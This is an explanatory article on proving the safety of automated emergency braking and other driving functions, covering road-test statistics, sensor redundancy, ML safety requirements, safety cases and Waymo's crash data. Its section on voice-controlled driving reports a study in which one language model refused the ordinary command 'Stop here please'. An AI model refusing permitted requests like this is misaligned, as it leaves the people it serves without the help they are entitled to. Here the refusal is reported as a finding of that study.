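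*STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to try to make software fail. If no input has exposed an error, the estimate gives an upper bound on the probability that an error remains undiscovered. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to machine learning by counting conditions that have appeared too few times as well as those that have never appeared. Including rarely seen conditions suits AEB because a single successful stop in heavy snow is weak evidence that the system works in snow.

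The estimate is less useful when there are many rare causes. The 30 causes seen only once are consistent with 15 unseen causes that each account for one wrong detection in a thousand, or with 15,000 that each account for one in a million. The estimate is 1.5% in both cases. But if the team collects another 2,000 wrong detections and fixes every new cause, the unseen share falls to about 0.2% in the first case and stays at almost 1.5% in the second. The number of causes seen exactly twice helps to distinguish the cases, because the team would expect about 30 in the first and almost none in the second.

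*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that such a "heavy tail" of surprises could defeat a strategy of driving until something fails and then fixing it. In *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, Squair (2018) relays safety researcher Phil Koopman's point that the problem may become visible only after sales begin. A cause that produces one needless stop per 100 million km has an 11% chance of appearing during an 11.5-million-km test. A million customers' cars covering 15 billion km a year would encounter it about 150 times a year.

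The method also assumes that observations are independent and that conditions stay the same. A tester controls how inputs arise in fuzzing, but on the road both the traffic and the car change. Koopman (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that software updates and changes in the operating environment can invalidate earlier driving experience. The result also depends on how engineers define a type of cause. They will find fewer new types if they count all misread signs as one type than if they count each kind of sign separately. The estimate gives the probability of something new, but not how badly it could hurt someone.

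### Ways to shorten the road test

Betschinske and colleagues rated ten methods for reducing the distance test cars must drive, including the split into exposure, control and severity described in the previous section. They concluded that no method is both broadly accepted and fully worked out, and that none can fully replace road testing. The car supplier Continental funded the study, and some Continental staff took part. The researchers call their ratings subjective, but they give reasons for each method that readers can check.

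A team can split the hazardous behaviour into a trigger and a response. AEB brakes needlessly only after it wrongly predicts a collision, and these false predictions are far more common than needless braking. Suppose the team runs its new software on 20 million km of recordings from older cars and finds 40,000 false predictions, none of which leads to braking. The team can then be 97.5% confident that fewer than one false prediction in 10,000 leads to braking. To meet the limit of one needless stop per 3.85 million km, the new car may make at most one false prediction per 355 km. If its real rate is one per 500 km, about 20,000 km of new driving should be enough to show with 97.5% confidence that it makes no more than one per 355 km. Together, the two results give at least 95% confidence that the car meets the limit on needless stops.

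The saving comes from reusing recordings of earlier driving, so collecting the 40,000 false predictions with the new car would save nothing. The team therefore has to show that the new car's false predictions resemble those in the recordings, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to correct for a difference. A new camera that makes fewer but more convincing errors could lead to more braking than the calculation allows.

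Sequential testing lets the team evaluate the results continuously. For a limit of one event per 3.85 million km, the team might design a test that a system exactly at the limit passes about 5% of the time and a system ten times better passes about 90% of the time. The car passes after 12.4 million km without an event, 22.2 million with one or 32.1 million with two. It fails if, for example, it has a second event within the first 10 million km. The minimum distance is slightly longer than the 11.5 million km of the ordinary test, but a good system is more likely to pass, and one unlucky event does not force the team to start again.

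Sequential testing protects the public only if the team sets the comparison correctly. One published proposal compared a barely acceptable system with a worse one, which shortened the test but removed the guarantee that a system over the limit would rarely pass. Sequential testing also doesn't help when an event is so serious that the team has to change the design.

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, which states how likely each possible event rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. A flat prior treats all rates as equally likely and leads to the same 11.5 million km. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near zero and reduces the distance to about 7.4 million km, although the team has learned nothing more about the car. Betschinske and colleagues therefore recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include earlier knowledge.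 For instance, a team could count 5 million event-free km from its previous model and drive only another 6.5 million. This would be justified if the new model were no worse than the old one, but the test is partly meant to establish that.

Extreme value analysis uses near misses to estimate the frequency of events that have not happened yet. Suppose the AEB software gives every predicted collision an urgency score and brakes when the score reaches 1.0. False predictions score above 0.6 once per 1,000 km, above 0.7 once per 10,000 km and above 0.8 once per 100,000 km. If the pattern continues, one will reach 1.0 about every 10 million km. The team can estimate this from a few hundred thousand kilometres of driving. When researchers applied the method to collisions in everyday driving, their results were consistent with accident statistics, and the method needed much less distance than an event-free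 test would.

Their results depended heavily on which measure of danger they chose. The method also needs near misses that lead gradually to the event. If a steel plate takes the score straight from zero to 1.0, the team can't foresee it from milder false predictions. For AEB, the team usually also needs access to signals inside the system.

Importance sampling means testing more often in difficult conditions and correcting the results afterwards. If low sun makes up 5% of customers' driving and causes 90% of needless stops, a team that does half its driving in low sun will see about nine times as many stops per kilometre. To correct for this, it counts each stop in low sun as 0.1 and every other stop as 1.9. But the team must already know where the stops occur. If it cannot rule out that they all happen in ordinary light, a test with this mix and no needless stops supports an upper limit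 on the stop rate about twice as high as a normal test of the same length would.

Betschinske and colleagues found no study that used this correction to justify a shorter road test. A road has too many features to describe with a few weights, and a route may produce more stops for reasons the team has misunderstood. They accept one simple version of the correction, leaving out driving in which the function is certain to be inactive. The test of the example AEB could leave out driving above 100 km/h, provided the function reliably switches off above that speed.

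In virtual driving, the team replays old recordings through new software. This common practice can make it unnecessary to repeat a complete road test after a software change. It works less well when the hardware changes, because a camera with a different resolution or mounting position would have recorded different images. In 2021 a supplier announced a system that converts old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but Betschinske and colleagues could find no details of how it works. Traffic may also have changed since the recordings were made.

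Scenario testing could also replace some of the driving, but the team would still need road data to check whether its list of scenarios was complete.

### Credit for independent sensors

Of the methods in this literature, redundancy reduces testing the most. Werling and colleagues show how, using a simplified version of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A camera, a radar and a lidar each check for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. An error in one sensor therefore can't cause a needless stop or prevent a necessary one.

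In the example, the team observes 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, in which the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. It estimates each sensor's failure probability as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), so that a sensor with no misses does not count as perfect. This gives p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

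p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

or about 1.1 in 100,000. A team that tested only the complete system would need about 91,000 encounters without a miss to reach the same estimate. Werling and colleagues round this to 100,000 and describe the saving as "a factor of 100". The exact figure is an illustration, and they warn that they have sacrificed some realism for clarity.

The calculation depends on the word "independently". Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculate what happens without it. For two systems that each fail with a small probability p, the probability that both fail together is about

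ρp + p²

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they coincide only by chance and 1 if they always coincide. Because p is so small, even a slight correlation makes the first term larger than the second. Applying the same reasoning to BMW's three sensors gives these results:

| Correlation between each pair | Missed pedestrians per million encounters | Reduction in data |
|---|---|---|
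| 0 | 11 | 91 times |
| 0.01 | 35 to 67 | 15 to 29 times |
| 0.1 | 280 to 570 | 2 to 4 times |

The ranges depend on how often all three sensors fail together.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher correlations between neural networks that classified handwritten letters and small photographs. Two networks trained on the same data had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate data lowered it to 0.57 to 0.66, while using a different network design made almost no difference. The researchers could train networks to fail at different times, but this made each network less accurate. To imitate different sensors, they also showed each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, which helped but did not achieve the full saving.

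These results do not transfer directly to cars. A camera and a radar work on different physical principles, so their errors probably have less in common than those of two networks processing the same image. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes independent errors as a reasonable assumption when sunlight blinds a camera and leaves the radar unaffected. The assumption fails when delayed data or a calibration error affects the combined picture, even though each sensor appears healthy.

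Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a "first analysis", and they train the sensor channels on separate data. They give an example in which radar and lidar both have difficulty distinguishing stationary objects from the background. Their remedy is to measure performance separately in each scenario and to include known common causes in the risk model. This removes some of the correlation, but they acknowledge that the rest is hard to estimate from so few failures.

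Measuring the correlation directly would cancel the saving. According to a formula from Gottschalk and colleagues, showing that two sensors are independent enough for a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about 270,000 observations, compared with about 300,000 for testing the complete system. A smaller test can easily miss a common cause. If one pedestrian in 10,000 is invisible to all three of BMW's sensors, the car misses about ten times as many pedestrians as calculated, but there is a 90% chance that no such pedestrian appears in 1,000 encounters.

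A manufacturer therefore has to justify independence mainly by engineering argument, by listing what could affect several sensors at once and testing each item. The more convincing the list, the more credit an assessor can give for redundancy. A common cause missing from the list is an unknown scenario, which the manufacturer can find only by driving the complete car. For AEB the credit is usually even smaller because, according to Betschinske and colleagues, a fully independent second channel is too expensive for most such systems.

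## Evidence for components that learn from data

The example AEB finds vehicles with a trained detector, a neural network that developers fit to labelled images instead of writing its rules by hand. They could extend the function to pedestrians in the same way. Nobody can describe in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, so the labelled images would serve as part of the specification. If none of them showed a person in a wheelchair, a requirement would be missing, and reviewers could not find the omission by reading the documents.

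A trained detector also never becomes free of errors. More training may correct its answers on some images and introduce errors on others, so developers aim for a low error rate. When the detector misses someone, engineers can't find a faulty line of code, because a network's behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights, none of which represents wheelchairs. In the steel plate case, they could trace the needless stop to a planning rule that accepted objects reported only by radar.

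Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, express the problem as a contract. For every input i that satisfies the assumptions A about the operating conditions, the output of the model M should satisfy a guarantee G:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

No trained model meets its guarantee for every input, so the developer has to show that the guarantee holds for a large enough share of inputs, weighted by how often each occurs on the road. Developers cannot observe this share directly during development, so they measure something simpler on a finite set of test images, such as recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds. They then assume that the measured share is close to the real one. Much of the work on AI components is justifying that assumption.

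### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in production vehicles. It covers both faults and functional insufficiencies, and it applies to some components that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. Hazard analysis is still done under the older standards, so work under ISO/PAS 8800 begins once the vehicle-level process has assigned a safety requirement to the AI component.

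Developers first turn that requirement into measurable ones for the component. They then give the dataset its own life cycle, in which they analyse what could be wrong with it, set requirements, design and collect it, check it and maintain it. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers must be able to trace safety requirements to dataset requirements and back. For example, a requirement to detect people at night would lead to a minimum number of night images. An engineer who wanted to delete some of those images could then see which requirement depended on them.

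The team then alternates between testing and analysis. If many of the pedestrians the detector misses are carrying umbrellas, the team may collect more images of people with umbrellas and retrain the detector. The team must then also repeat the tests the detector had already passed, because retraining can change every weight. An AI system modified after release also has to be retested, and it needs new approval before it returns to the road.

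All this evidence is used in a project-specific assurance argument. The document sets no detailed requirements on the product or the process because, ISO explains, uses of AI are too varied and the technology changes too fast. A manufacturer that follows the document completely must still justify every number itself. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of such numbers for the software that decides whether a car is on a road suitable for hands-off driving. They require at least 99% correct classifications, no more than one false classification in ten hours, and a new confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, the software makes at least 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An error rate of 1% would mean at least 1,800 errors in that time, so the limit of one false classification is far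 stricter than the 99% requirement.

At 100 km/h, even one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, while Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million km as an example of a risk target. To meet that target, the manufacturer would still need evidence that at most one error in a thousand leads to such an event. The researchers present the list as a proof of concept and propose to close such gaps by comparing test results with the risk target and tightening the requirements, for example by raising the minimum confidence from 0.80 to 0.85.

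### From a limit on injuries to a miss rate

The following trace does the same for the pedestrian detector, for a car travelling at 50 km/h. The figures are invented.

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians hit because AEB did not brake in time | At most 1 per 100 million km | Judgement about acceptable risk |
| Emergencies in which the driver does not brake for a pedestrian | 1 per 2 million km | Accident and driving data |
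| Share of these emergencies that AEB may miss | 2% | Calculation |
| Part of that share allowed to the detector | 1% | Judgement; the rest is for the planner and brakes |
| Images before braking has to begin | 10 | Calculation, if the pedestrian comes into view at 30 metres |
| Images in which the detector must find the pedestrian | 3 | Design decision |
| Permitted miss rate per image | Between 1% and 39% | Judgement about how misses cluster |

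The car needs about 16 metres to stop. That leaves 14 metres, which it covers in one second while the camera takes ten images. The range in the last row is wide because of the clustering of errors described earlier. If misses are independent from one image to the next, the detector can miss 39% of images and still find the pedestrian at least three times in 99% of emergencies. If it finds a given person either in every image or in none, it can miss only 1% of images to achieve the same result.

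The team can avoid this guess by setting the requirement per approach. In at least 99% of approaches, the detector must find the pedestrian in three of the ten images. The test data must then consist of whole approaches instead of single images. To show the 99% rate with 95% confidence, the team needs 299 independent approaches without a failure.

If all 299 approaches show adults in daylight, they provide no evidence about children at dusk. Requiring the same proof for each of 12 combinations of light, clothing and body size raises the number to 3,588. Choosing those 12 combinations is another judgement, as is deciding how to label a pedestrian who is mostly hidden behind a parked car. Filming the same few actors repeatedly would also produce far fewer independent approaches than the number filmed.

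Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, made such a trace for a function that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. They begin with a limit for the whole vehicle, whose probability of leaving the safe part of the road must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. They then use the widths of the car and the lane to derive that the error in the estimated position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 images in a row.

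To derive an error rate per image from this limit, they assume that errors persist and multiply the probability of an error by 1.05 with each image. This gives a required accuracy of 97.3%. Multiplying the 143 resulting values together reproduces the figure, but the values exceed 1 from the 76th image on, so they are not valid probabilities. If errors were independent, a detector that was wrong in 86% of images would meet the same limit. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors persist.

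Shahbeigi and colleagues then set the requirement at 88.9%, which allows four times as many errors as the calculation did. They justify this by other safeguards in the design and by validation results. They also require recall above 91% and precision (the share of reported lane markings that are real) above 99.5%. They leave deriving dataset requirements from these figures to future work.

Tracing is still useful because it lets an assessor see that the requirement changed from 97.3% to 88.9% and ask for the evidence behind the change. The assessor could not do this if the developers had only stated the 88.9% figure.

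Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, from Bosch and the University of York, derived safety requirements for detecting pedestrians at crossings. The closest published match to the running example is SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency braking function that runs in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) contains the complete safety case for SMIRK's trained detector. Although the developers chose a minimal operational design domain (ODD), the safety case was large.

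### When 39,800 passes out of 40,000 are too few

It can be hard to show that a component meets even a well-derived requirement. In a hypothetical example, a detector has to pass 98% of its tests and passes 39,800 of 40,000, or 99.5%. When the team allows for wrong labels in the test data and for the lack of proof that the data represent real driving, the lower confidence bound falls below the 98% target.

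Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, propose a method for including such doubts when a team evaluates a safety requirement. It uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, adding up to 1. Herd and Burton calculate the three from r passes and s failures:

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

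With 40,000 tests, almost no uncertainty remains, provided the labels are sound and the data are representative. If the team's belief that the labels are sound is 0.995, it multiplies b and d by 0.995 and adds the remainder to u. It then does the same with its belief that the data are representative. Both belief values are invented, like the test count and the target.

| Evidence considered | Belief | Uncertainty | Expected pass rate | Lower 95% bound |
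|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test count alone | 0.99495 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| Belief of 0.995 in the labels | 0.98998 | 0.00505 | 99.25% | 98.4% |
| Also a belief of 0.99 in representativeness | 0.98008 | 0.01500 | 98.76% | 96.9% |

The expected pass rate hardly changes, but the lower bound ends up below the target. After both adjustments, the evidence is equivalent to about 131 tests. Running 400,000 tests with the same pass rate would leave the bound at 96.9%, because the remaining uncertainty does not come from the number of tests. The team would gain more by rechecking labels or comparing the test data with recordings from customers' routes.

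The true pass rate can be lower than the adjusted bound. For example, if the test data lack a type of object that makes up 5% of real encounters, and the detector never recognises it, the true pass rate would be about 94.5%. The bound can also be too low, because some of the 200 failures may be correct answers that were marked wrong because of labelling errors. The method has the benefit of making the team write down its belief values, but these are expert judgements, and a team under pressure could choose 0.999 where a sceptic would choose 0.95.

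Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* describes a similar reduction for a traffic-sign classifier. The measured recall of 98% falls to 96% after allowing for measurement uncertainty, and to about 95% after also considering calibration (how well the model's confidence matches its success rate). *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts from a detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones and adds uncertainty because the dataset's quality is not fully known.

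Both examples still produce one figure for a whole test set. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes separate guarantees for each driving situation, since a detector that performs well on average may perform much worse in some situations.

### One noise limit for many situations

Averages cause the same problem in models that plan the car's path. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces a path and a written explanation, for example that the car is slowing down because the vehicle ahead is braking. In *When and How Severely*, Abhinaw Priyadershi and Jelena Frtunikj of NVIDIA tested one such model, Alpamayo R1, on 1,996 recordings of real driving. They disturbed each recording in eight ways, which gave 15,968 disturbed runs: darkening, brightening, two densities of fog and four levels of image noise.

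For each situation, the study looked for the highest noise level at which the average path error stayed within 15% of its value on clean images. For all recordings together, this limit was 50, and the highest level tested was 70. The study also measured how far the path moved from the one the model had planned on clean images. The disturbance changed the written explanation in a third of runs, and in these runs the path moved about five times as far as in the others. The study sorted these runs into six bands by size of deviation and counted the top two as severe.

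| Situation | Noise limit | Severe share of runs with a changed explanation | Those severe runs as a share of all disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 50 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 50 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 70 | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Turning right | 70 | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Crossing an intersection | 70 | 8.8% | 3.1% |
| Responding to a stop signal | 70 | 11.8% | 2.9% |

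The last column is calculated from the published counts. A single limit of 50 would be needlessly strict in four of the six situations. It may be too loose in a seventh, edging to the right around an obstacle, where the limit was 30, but that figure comes from only seven recordings. Stop signals have a loose noise limit but the highest severe share in the table, which is the mismatch mentioned earlier.

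Priyadershi and Frtunikj explain the pattern by the kind of detail each task needs. A traffic light stands out even in a noisy image, but a wrong decision about it changes the whole path. Keeping a distance depends on finer detail, and errors there tend to be small. They conclude that failures at intersections are rare but large. Their counts support the claim that these failures are large but not that they are rare, since the explanation changed in 36% of disturbed runs at intersections, compared with 26% in lane keeping.

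Some of the noise limits are also uncertain. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the recordings, the limit for stop signals was 70 in only 56% of the samples. They tested one model on one dataset and chose the 15% margin themselves. They simulated no collisions, so "severe" means a large deviation, not an injury. The case against a single limit is still sound, because it depends only on the finding that situations differ, not on the exact limit for each.

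The researchers found that the explanation changed by comparing two runs on the same scene, one clean and one disturbed. A car driving in fog has only the foggy image, so it can't make this comparison to warn of a problem during the drive.

### Arguing for a system trained end to end

A driving system trained end to end, from camera image to path, has no separate pedestrian detector, so engineers cannot trace injuries to a detector's miss rate. They also cannot calculate credit for independent sensors when one network combines all the sensors' signals internally. Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that automotive safety standards do not yet cover planners like Alpamayo, and they use ISO 21448 as the nearest framework.

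Their proposed argument for release treats the model as a black box. A situation passes if the noise stays below its limit and the share of severe deviations stays within a budget. This suits a manufacturer that buys a model and cannot retrain it or examine its weights. But the argument covers only disturbed images, and the researchers do not say how to derive the budget from a level of risk society would accept.

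ISO/PAS 8800 is not restricted to particular AI methods, so its requirements for data, testing and monitoring can still apply. A team can also still use evidence about the whole car, including scenario tests and distances driven without an event. This evidence is expensive to collect, and the team has to collect much of it again whenever it retrains the network. A manufacturer can reduce its dependence on the network by adding a separate automatic emergency braking system with its own sensor, which engineers can specify and test in the usual way.

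### Language models that take the driver's commands

Some developers want to let drivers control a car by speaking to a large language model. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examined this idea with Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes the driver's words, passes them to a language model and runs the control script the model selects. The researchers spoke 30 commands to each of four models in a test without a moving car.

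Delay was the first obstacle. GPT-3.5 Turbo took 1.8 seconds on average to turn speech into a script, GPT-5.2 took 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 took 3.7. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 51 metres in 1.8 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which reasons before it answers, once took 105 seconds, in which the car would travel almost 3 km. Transcription accounted for more than a second of the average delay, so a faster language model would only partly solve the problem.

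The choice of script was also unreliable. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request, while the other three models stopped the vehicle. When the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, the transcription returned an empty text, and Claude Opus 4.5 selected a change to the left. In SOTIF terms, the model failed to contain an insufficiency in the transcription component, since the system should not change lanes in response to an empty text.

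Feakins and colleagues also object to how current proposals divide responsibility. A carmaker that trains its own detector can control the data and trace them to a requirement, but one that buys a general-purpose model has to show that the model is safe in its car without controlling the data or the training. It can add written instructions, but it relies on the same model to follow them. Under ISO/PAS 8800, AI behaviour should match human values and the intent of the system, but the document has only a few short sections on the subject.

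The researchers set out a safety argument against delayed steering, with one branch for delay and one for misaligned behaviour, but could complete neither. For instance, they could not say how a safety monitor for the model would work. Their experiment shows that these failures can happen, but thirty commands are too few to estimate how often. The refusal also came from the oldest of the four models, and newer models may respond faster.

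The four models' outputs matched those of Talk2Drive's own keyword rules 57% to 70% of the time, but the researchers do not treat the rules' outputs as correct answers. For a command to speed up, the rules and all four models output a change to the left lane. A carmaker that replaced the language model with fixed rules would get faster, more predictable responses, but it would still have to check what each command makes the car do.

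## Arguing for release and checking the claim in service

When testing ends, the manufacturer has a specification, a hazard analysis, test results and a driving record, and must judge whether they justify selling the function. It sets out that judgement in a safety case so that someone else can check it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The team starts with one broad claim and divides it into claims narrow enough to support with evidence.

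### A small safety case for AEB

The top claim for the example AEB could be that "software version 4.2 poses no unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies when ordinary drivers use this car on public roads." Faults and cyberattacks need separate arguments. The table divides the claim into four parts, using figures from the earlier examples and a few new invented ones.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Questions for the assessor |
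|---|---|---|---|
| **Known scenarios:** at most 0.5 collisions per million km with a stationary vehicle | Track tests and simulations, which give an estimate of 0.4 | The simulated camera and brakes match the real ones; drivers fail to brake 20 times per million km | Which cases did the simulated car only just pass, and did the team repeat them with the real car? |
| **Unknown scenarios:** at most one needless stop per 3.85 million km | 11.5 million km without a needless stop | Test routes and weather match customers' driving; the software stayed the same | How many earlier attempts failed? Who decided which stops were needless? |
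| **Misuse:** drivers keep watching the road and notice when AEB has switched off | Two-week trials with 200 drivers, including trials with a blinded camera | Drivers behave the same way after a year | Did the company recruit its own staff? Did anyone start braking later? |
| **Specific road users:** no known scenario puts anyone at unreasonable risk | A review of every test stop by place and cause | The test cars passed the places that cause trouble | What happens to a driver who passes the same misleading sign every day? |

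An assessor also has to check whether the sub-claims together justify the top claim. Here they don't, because the 11.5 million km show only that needless stops are rare, and no row covers unknown scenarios in which AEB brakes late or not at all, such as a type of trailer that the detector never recognises. This gap is easier to see in one table than in forty test reports. The team needs a fifth sub-claim, which it could support with shadow-mode data and an estimate of undiscovered causes.

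Some shortfalls call for a condition on release instead of a redesign. For example, two weeks is too short to show whether drivers come to rely on automatic emergency braking (AEB). The manufacturer could sell the car in one country first and measure whether drivers there brake later over several months. It should set a deadline for the measurement and a limit on the acceptable change in advance, because there is little pressure to collect the missing evidence once the cars are selling well.

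### Recording the case against release

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, and they notice supporting evidence more readily than contrary evidence. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), presents a method to counter this bias. The team must search for defeaters, specific reasons to doubt a claim or the reasoning behind it, and keep them in the safety case along with the answers. The team can also write a countercase, which argues for the opposite conclusion.

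*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) names two kinds of defeater, rebutting and undercutting. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. Suppose a pilot fleet with the same AEB software records three needless stops in 2 million km. A system exactly at the limit would record three or more over that distance less than 2% of the time, so the fleet's record contradicts the sub-claim about unknown scenarios.

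An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports a claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, the reviewers of the 11.5 million km may have excused needless stops because they saw only video. To answer this, the team could have a second group review all the activations using the full sensor data. If the second group finds no needless stop, the defeater is itself defeated, and the team keeps it on file with its answer. If the group finds one, the event-free test has failed.

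A team that cannot refute a doubt can change the system or the argument to reduce it, or accept it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to safeguards on an AI model, explains that the method lets a team disregard a minor residual doubt when weighing the evidence. The method sets no numerical threshold for sufficient confidence, so practitioners have to propose one.

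A team can wrongly judge a doubt to be minor. Suppose the AEB team notes that its test included too little driving in low sun and records this as minor. In the earlier example, that shortage let a system at the limit pass 43% of the time instead of 5%. An assessor should therefore read the list of accepted doubts first and ask for the calculation behind each "minor" rating. An empty list is also a bad sign, because every test in the previous sections rests on assumptions that someone could question.

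Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, published its approach to safety cases in 2023. Francesca Favarò and colleagues wrote it and later published a related proposal in the *Journal of Safety Research*. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises the approach as layered, dynamic and credible. Waymo defines hazards and acceptance criteria in layers that cover the vehicle's hardware, driving behaviour and operation in service. The company treats safety first as a property that emerges during development, then as an acceptable prediction at release, and afterwards as confidence that grows with use. A separate Case Credibility Assessment examines whether the claims, arguments and evidence are reasonable and trustworthy.

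In the assessment, as in a search for defeaters, someone examines the argument as well as the car. Waymo has published the method but not the complete safety case, so outsiders cannot see which doubts the company recorded or how it answered them.

### What UL 4600 asks for

ISO 21448 requires a manufacturer to evaluate its evidence and justify release, but it leaves the form of the argument largely open. UL 4600 requires a safety case. Koopman led the drafting of this standard, which the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020. It covers automated products that operate without a human supervisor, so it applies to robotaxis but not to AEB.

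UL 4600 is also broader than ISO 21448. Its safety case must cover faults, functional insufficiencies, maintenance, the supply chain and the people around the vehicle, including those who load, clean or repair it. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes, and a developer who leaves out a required item must explain why. Someone independent of the developers must assess the safety case. Like ISO 21448, UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk, so a well-argued case could conform even if its risk limit is too high.

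Its most useful addition for the years after release is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that the developer ties to a claim in the safety case. In the AEB example, the team might assume that drivers wrongly override emergency braking with the accelerator in no more than 2% of interventions. If the rate on the road turns out to be 6%, the assumption is false and the claim that depends on it needs new support, even if nobody has crashed.

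ISO has since published its own document for Levels 3 and 4, ISO/TS 5083. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, it gives guidance on design, testing and activities after deployment. It exempts systems that were in operation or development before its publication, including many of those on the road today.

### What to monitor after release

Crashes are too rare and come too late to serve as the only warning. An AEB manufacturer would also record interventions, overrides, hard braking by the driver that the system did not predict, and owners' complaints. The manufacturer would also watch for changes outside the car, such as new road signs or a new type of vehicle.

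The European Commission tested two such early indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both measures suit conflicts that build up gradually rather than a sudden stop at a steel plate.

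When monitoring reveals a new triggering condition, the team has to estimate how often customers will meet it, which may differ from how often they have met it so far. Suppose a road authority installs a new sign at 200 places. In a month, a fleet of a million customers' cars passes these signs 500,000 times and brakes needlessly 50 times, or once in 10,000 passes. The fleet covers 1.25 billion km a month, so a limit of one needless stop per 3.85 million km allows about 325. The 50 stops are within that limit, but if the authority plans 20,000 such signs on equally busy roads, the same weakness will cause about 5,000 stops a month.

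The manufacturer's response then depends on the severity and the time available. It can keep monitoring the condition if it is rare and mild. It can restrict the function at once, for example by requiring the radar to confirm anything the camera detects near such a sign, while engineers work on a lasting remedy. If the weakness amounts to a safety defect, the manufacturer has to recall the cars. In the United States, this applies even when the remedy is an over-the-air software update.

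A remedy also changes the system that the safety case describes, so the argument for version 4.2 doesn't establish that 4.3 is safe. The team has to identify which claims depend on the changed component and gather new evidence for each of them. For example, a new tracker that filters out signs more reliably could also discard a stationary car for half a second.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo monitors whether its cars meet the metrics on which it approved their release, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). It also publishes a comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo gives these crash rates per million miles:

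| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The confidence intervals in the table are recalculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions, treating the benchmark as exact. Waymo shows its own intervals in charts. The first interval is the widest because the published figures correspond to only three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The headline outcomes don't include a separate death rate. Even if nobody had died, 271 million miles would be slightly too few to show a death rate below the US average, according to the formula used in "Driving to Safety".

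Waymo's injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes, which make up almost half of all its injury crashes, were only 48% less frequent. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused, which probably explains part of this difference.

The benchmark comes from police records and traffic volumes in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and the company publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the analysis. Several choices still affect the result:

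- **Unreported crashes.** The injury benchmark assumes that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. This is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities. Without the correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.
- **Location.** Waymo adjusts the benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive. San Francisco has 30% of the miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, so an error in that city's benchmark would matter most.
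- **Time of day.** Crash rates are higher late at night, but the traffic data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot correct for this.
- **The drivers and cars.** The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers as well as old cars. Koopman and Widen's objection to crediting an automated system with the safety of a newer vehicle applies here.

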